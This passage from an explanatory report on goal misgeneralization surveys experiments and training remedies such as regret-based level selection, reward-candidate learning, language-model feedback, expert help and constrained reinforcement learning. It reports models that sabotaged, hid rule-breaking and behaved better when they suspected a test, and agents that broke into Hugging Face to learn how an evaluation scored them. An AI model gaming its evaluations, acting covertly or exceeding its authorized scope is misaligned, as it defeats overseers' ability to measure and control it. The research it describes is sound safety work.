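| Simulated quadcopter | Ignored safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoided forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Language model managing customer records | Ignored safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language model managing customer records | Followed safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The language models copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by about 9.5 for the agent with the safe teacher and by about 1.2 for the agent with the other teacher.

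Slutzky and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this, using a simple control problem in which safety means coping with disturbances. They ask how sharply the best controller can change when the task changes slightly. If it changes more sharply, an agent is more likely to go wrong between the tasks it has seen. Let L be the greatest rate of change. When the system has only one dimension, and under further technical conditions, their theorem reduces to

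L(safe) ≥ L(unsafe) / (a · (2 + 4b²/r))

Here a is how strongly the current state carries over to the next, b is how strongly actions affect it, and r is how heavily the reward penalizes effort. When b and r are both 1, the right-hand side is L(unsafe)/(6a). If a is 0.05, the safe controller can change at least 3.3 times as sharply as the unsafe one. If a is 0.2, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.83 times, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. But in the researchers' numerical tests, the safe controller consistently changed more sharply, even where the theorem didn't guarantee it.

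This explanation doesn't involve a wrong goal, because an agent could give safety the right priority and still not know what safety requires in a new task. The experiments also measured errors in imitation, not how often agents broke a safety rule, and they didn't use reinforcement learning.

Safety training can last when agents receive it while using tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that were trained for safety with simulated tools and then trained for helpfulness. They kept 84% of their safety gains. Because the kind of situation stayed the same, the result doesn't show that safety learned in chat will carry over to tool use.

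Anthropic found a clear case in which safety training didn't carry over. Its November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely, even attempting sabotage. After safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chat, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

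The original problem was a flawed reward that gave cheating a high score. But the safety training that followed didn't determine how the models would behave outside chat, much as a maze with the cheese always in the corner doesn't determine whether an agent learns to seek the cheese or the corner. More varied safety training helped. Attempted sabotage, though, is hard to explain as a failure to notice that a rule applied.

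### Models that may recognize a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, this training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%.

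However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If training raises the share of test runs in which it suspects a test from 20% to 90%, the measured rate of rule-breaking falls from 4% to 0.5%. In real use, where it doesn't suspect a test, the model still breaks the rule in 5% of runs.

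Such a model could have learned to follow rules when someone might be checking. Someone always checks during training, so this proxy leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal. The behaviour would differ only when the model believes a situation is real. The same problem could affect the robot experiments. If models refuse more often when they suspect a test, they could refuse even less often in real use than they did in the experiments.

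### Agents that exceeded their authorized scope

Some failures in 2026 happened outside experiments designed to test whether safety rules carry over. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

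These reports do not establish that goal misgeneralization was the cause. Agents that try to find out how a test scores them may have learned this because gaming the score earned reward in training, which would be reward hacking. An agent may also overstep a limit because its instructions were unclear, or because it didn't recognize the limit or gave it too little weight. To identify goal misgeneralization, investigators would need to know what the training rewarded, then change the conditions to see which goal the agent kept pursuing.

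## Training methods that act on the learned goal

Designers can make an agent more likely to learn the intended goal by training it in situations where that goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. They can create these situations themselves, use an algorithm that searches for them, or have a person or another model give guidance when the agent encounters one. In experiments with small games, each approach has made agents reach the intended target more often. None of these experiments included a cost limit, but research on robust constrained learning suggests how to add one.

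### Moving the coin in a few training levels

The simplest method is to vary the feature that separates the goals. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of each agent's training levels. They then tested every agent with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made this much less common, and larger shares reduced it further.

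The mistake that training corrected was small. An agent that only runs right still hits many randomly placed coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59% of test levels. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin in 2% of training levels would lose about 0.8% of its return (0.02 × 0.41). This estimate is rough because the two teams scored their agents differently.

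Designers have to know what to vary. More varied layouts would not have helped, so someone had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

### Training where regret is highest

An algorithm can search for revealing levels that the designers haven't thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base the search on regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. For a policy π in level θ,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of J(π′; θ) − J(π; θ)

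In the earlier maze example, the corner-seeker has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 0.98 when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, the corner-seeker's average regret is 0.0098, but its maximum regret is 0.98.

Ordinary training keeps the average low. Minimax expected regret instead looks for the policy that does best on whatever mix of levels is worst for it:

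minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is a distribution over levels, and G(π; Λ) is the average regret on it. An algorithm called the adversary chooses Λ.

By Theorem 2 in the paper, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return on the intended goal in deployment is within ε of the best possible. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's regret is at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. With an ε of 0.02, the maze agent must score at least 0.96 in deployment, compared with 0.098 for the corner-seeker.

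An adversary that selects for low return instead of high regret could choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. No policy can succeed in those mazes, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Their regret is zero, so a regret-based adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

### How the adversary worked in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The simpler one stores the levels in which it estimates the agent's regret to be highest. At some steps, it draws new levels at random and estimates the agent's regret in them. At others, the agent trains on stored levels and the adversary updates its estimates. A maze with misplaced cheese may turn up only once in a thousand draws, but once it is stored, the agent can train on it repeatedly. The second adversary, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels to produce more like them.

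To estimate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in a level. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. The experiments also included an exact version, which solves each level with a separate algorithm.

The baseline was domain randomization, the ordinary training on randomly drawn levels described earlier. In the mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

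The other combinations failed when revealing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original mix contained no revealing levels.

Poor regret estimates caused a different failure. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests were scarce in the revealing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance. Suppose a level has three chests worth 1 each, and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one now, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 2, so the adversary discards a level the agent needs to train on.

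The researchers also tested one agent from each training set-up in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods, or with revealing levels more often, found the cheese in more of the positions. Some agents had therefore learned to seek cheese in only part of the maze.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that learning can then stall. Once the agent's regret is as low as the worst levels allow, the adversary keeps choosing those levels, even if the agent could still improve on others. A wrong goal might survive if it causes less regret on the other levels than the unavoidable amount. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, lets the agent keep learning after ordinary regret-based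 training has stalled.

### Learning two possible rewards

Armstrong and colleagues took a different approach, in which the agent identifies more than one reward function that could explain its training. Their algorithm, ACE, worked as follows in CoinRun:

1. The agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end and recorded which situations earned reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, mainly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
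3. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person compared a picture of success under each candidate and chose the correct one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

The agent then got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple rule of always moving right. A "prudent" agent, which skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates, got it in 65.4%.

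A single human answer produced a real improvement, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also needed access to levels with the coin in new places, which training had not provided. ACE is proprietary, so other teams can't easily check the result, and two of the researchers worked for the company behind it.

Changing the goal also changed how the agent behaved around danger. In one level, the ordinary agent stayed on the left because it couldn't get past some monsters to the far end. The ACE agent didn't need to get past them, so it took a route the ordinary agent avoided, jumping straight to the coin and getting it before the monsters came near. This turned out well, but correcting an agent's goal can change the risks it takes, so designers should measure those risks again.

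### Feedback from a language model

A language model can suggest situations where the intended and learned goals might differ and judge what the agent does in them. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this on an agent trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in an upper-right region. They assumed that designers had no reward signal for other mazes, since otherwise the designers could train the agent in those mazes too.

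After two thirds of the agent's training, the researchers showed 300 of its routes to GPT-4 and asked how the agent might fail in new settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the possibility that the agent had learned to go to the cheese's location instead of to the cheese. The answers also listed other problems, such as larger mazes and new starting points, so the researchers still had to choose which suggestion to follow.

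They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of the resulting routes. GPT-4 tended to choose whichever route came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of training, in the original mazes.

The method improved performance on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten region sizes and matched ordinary training for the other three. It helped most at size 4 and made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. It failed at size 1 because the two goals produce equal trajectories in the original mazes, so no reward model could separate them once the agent had returned to those mazes.

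GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes it tried, but it correctly judged whether a given route reached the cheese in 77% of cases. Half of those routes reached it, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Designers who rely on a judge this unreliable risk replacing an ambiguous reward with an incorrect one.

The timing of the feedback may matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that preferences from one stage of training often persisted through the next. Feedback given in the last third of training may therefore have to change a goal the agent has already learned. Moving the cheese from the start would avoid this problem.

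### Asking an expert for help

An agent might also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the next action.

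The researchers first measured uncertainty from the agent's action probabilities, for example by whether its preferred action had an unusually low probability. With each of the five such measures, the agent collected more coins, even when it rarely asked for help. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom asked when it came across the coin in an unusual place.

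An agent with the wrong goal can be quite certain about what to do. The CoinRun agent had learned to run right, so a coin in the middle of the level did not make it less certain. Its uncertainty rose only when running right stopped working.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a method that detects unusual images. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the image than on the image itself, but even then it did only about as well as asking the expert for help at random moments. Random requests clearly beat the five measures based on action probabilities, perhaps because they brought in the expert before the agent had missed the coin.

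To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two systems in the test levels to decide when to ask. The system given the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The system given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's internal representation apparently contained no usable information about the coin, so no method based on it could detect that the coin had moved.

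Of the three proposals from 2023 and 2024, this one has the clearest large-scale follow-up. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back, in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. The paper's CoinRun test changed the difficulty of the levels but not the coin's position, so it shows how hard it is to time requests in general but doesn't test whether an agent has learned the wrong goal.

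Expert help of this kind, like a shield, leaves the policy unchanged. To change the goal, designers would have to train the agent on the expert's choices.

### Adding a cost limit to the search

An adversary could look for levels that raise cost as well as levels that reveal a wrong goal. Robust constrained reinforcement learning already deals with a similar problem, in which the agent must stay within its limit under the worst conditions it might face:

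maximize over π: min over ω of J(π, ω), subject to max over ω of C(π, ω) ≤ d

Here ω stands for conditions outside the agent's control, such as friction or another driver's behaviour. The worst ω for return may not be the worst for cost. Moving the cheese might lower return most, while moving a hazard might raise cost most.

In an ordinary CMDP, the right value of the adjustable multiplier makes the best penalized score equal to the best return within the limit, as 4/3 did for the delivery robot. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove with a two-state example that this can fail when conditions are uncertain. Methods that rely on a multiplier may then miss the best safe policy. The paper's alternative algorithm uses no multiplier. In a grid world and a task about driving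 a car up a hill, it stayed safe under uncertain conditions, whereas a method that ignored the uncertainty could break its limit.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, keep a penalty but apply it only above the limit:

J(π, ω) − λ · max(0, C(π, ω) − d)

The multiplier λ stays fixed at a high value. Suppose it is 30 and the limit is 0.05. If the agent always enters a hazard in a maze, the penalty is 30 × 0.95 = 28.5, while missing the cheese lowers the return by at most 1. The adversary therefore first picks mazes where the agent enters a hazard. Once the agent stays within the limit in every maze, the penalty is zero, and the adversary picks mazes where the agent misses the cheese.

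Ganguly and colleagues tested their algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright, while an adversary disturbed speeds and angles. In the cart task, the algorithm stayed under its cost limit and earned nearly the maximum reward. A version without this constraint went over the limit from about the 1,000th episode onwards. In the pendulum task, the unconstrained version earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. The adversaries changed how objects moved but not the target's position, so the results don't show whether such training would correct a wrong goal.

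To combine a cost limit with minimax regret, designers would also have to change how they measure regret. In some levels, all the parcels might be across the road that the delivery robot must never cross. A robot that obeys the rule delivers nothing there, so its ordinary regret is as high as possible. The adversary would keep choosing those levels, and learning would stall in the way that Beukman and colleagues describe, or the robot would learn to cross the road. Designers can avoid this by comparing the robot only with policies that obey the limit in that level:

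G_d(π; θ) = max over π′ with C(π′; θ) ≤ d of J(π′; θ) − J(π; θ)

Regret is then zero for an obedient robot on a level where every parcel is across the road, but not on a level where parcels are in an unusual but permitted aisle.

Theorem 2 extends to this case. If a policy has a cost of at most d and a G_d of at most ε in every level, then under any deployment mix its expected cost is at most d and its expected return is within ε of that of the best policy that obeys the limit in each level. This per-level limit is stricter than the one in an ordinary CMDP, where a policy can exceed the limit in some levels and make up for it in others. Training this way is also harder, because the adversary has to estimate the best safe return, and even the best unrestricted return was hard to estimate with keys and chests. No one seems to have published an experiment that tries it.

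### Constraints that separate suspected goals

When designers suspect that an agent may learn either of two goals, they can write a constraint that an agent pursuing only one of them would satisfy, such as the limit on reaching the corner while the cheese is elsewhere. More generally, they can require a minimum return under each of a set of candidate rewards, like those from ACE.

Requiring a minimum score under each candidate goal differs from averaging the scores, which is what the prudent agent did. Suppose one policy always reaches the end of the level and gets the coin 60% of the time, while another reaches the end 80% of the time and gets the coin 75% of the time. The first policy has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.775, but requiring at least 0.7 under each goal rules it out. The requirement works only in levels where the coin is away from the end, and it may be impossible to meet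 if the agent doesn't have time to reach both.

A constraint can also limit how often the agent asks for help. Danesh and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each step under expert control, which is hard to set for the same reason as any fixed penalty. A limit of one step in twenty, for example, would let designers state directly how much of the expert's time they can spare, but it would not make the agent ask at the right moments.

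### Correct feedback where the goals differ

All these methods need the agent to encounter or recognize a situation where the goals differ, and to receive correct feedback there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume both. They suggest that simulators and learned models of the world can supply a very wide range of levels, but acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in unusual levels.

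An adversary can make such errors more harmful. Suppose the reward is wrong in one level in a thousand because a sensor registers a picture of cheese as real cheese. Under domain randomization, that level has little influence. But an agent that correctly seeks real cheese appears to have high regret there, so a regret-based adversary may select the level repeatedly until the agent learns to seek the picture. The same can happen with cost if the adversary finds a place where the cost signal counts harmless contact as a collision.

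For some tasks, a broader search makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of the engineer who labels code, an adversary could find exactly the code that the engineer mislabels. An honest agent would then appear to have high regret, and training would teach it to imitate the engineer.
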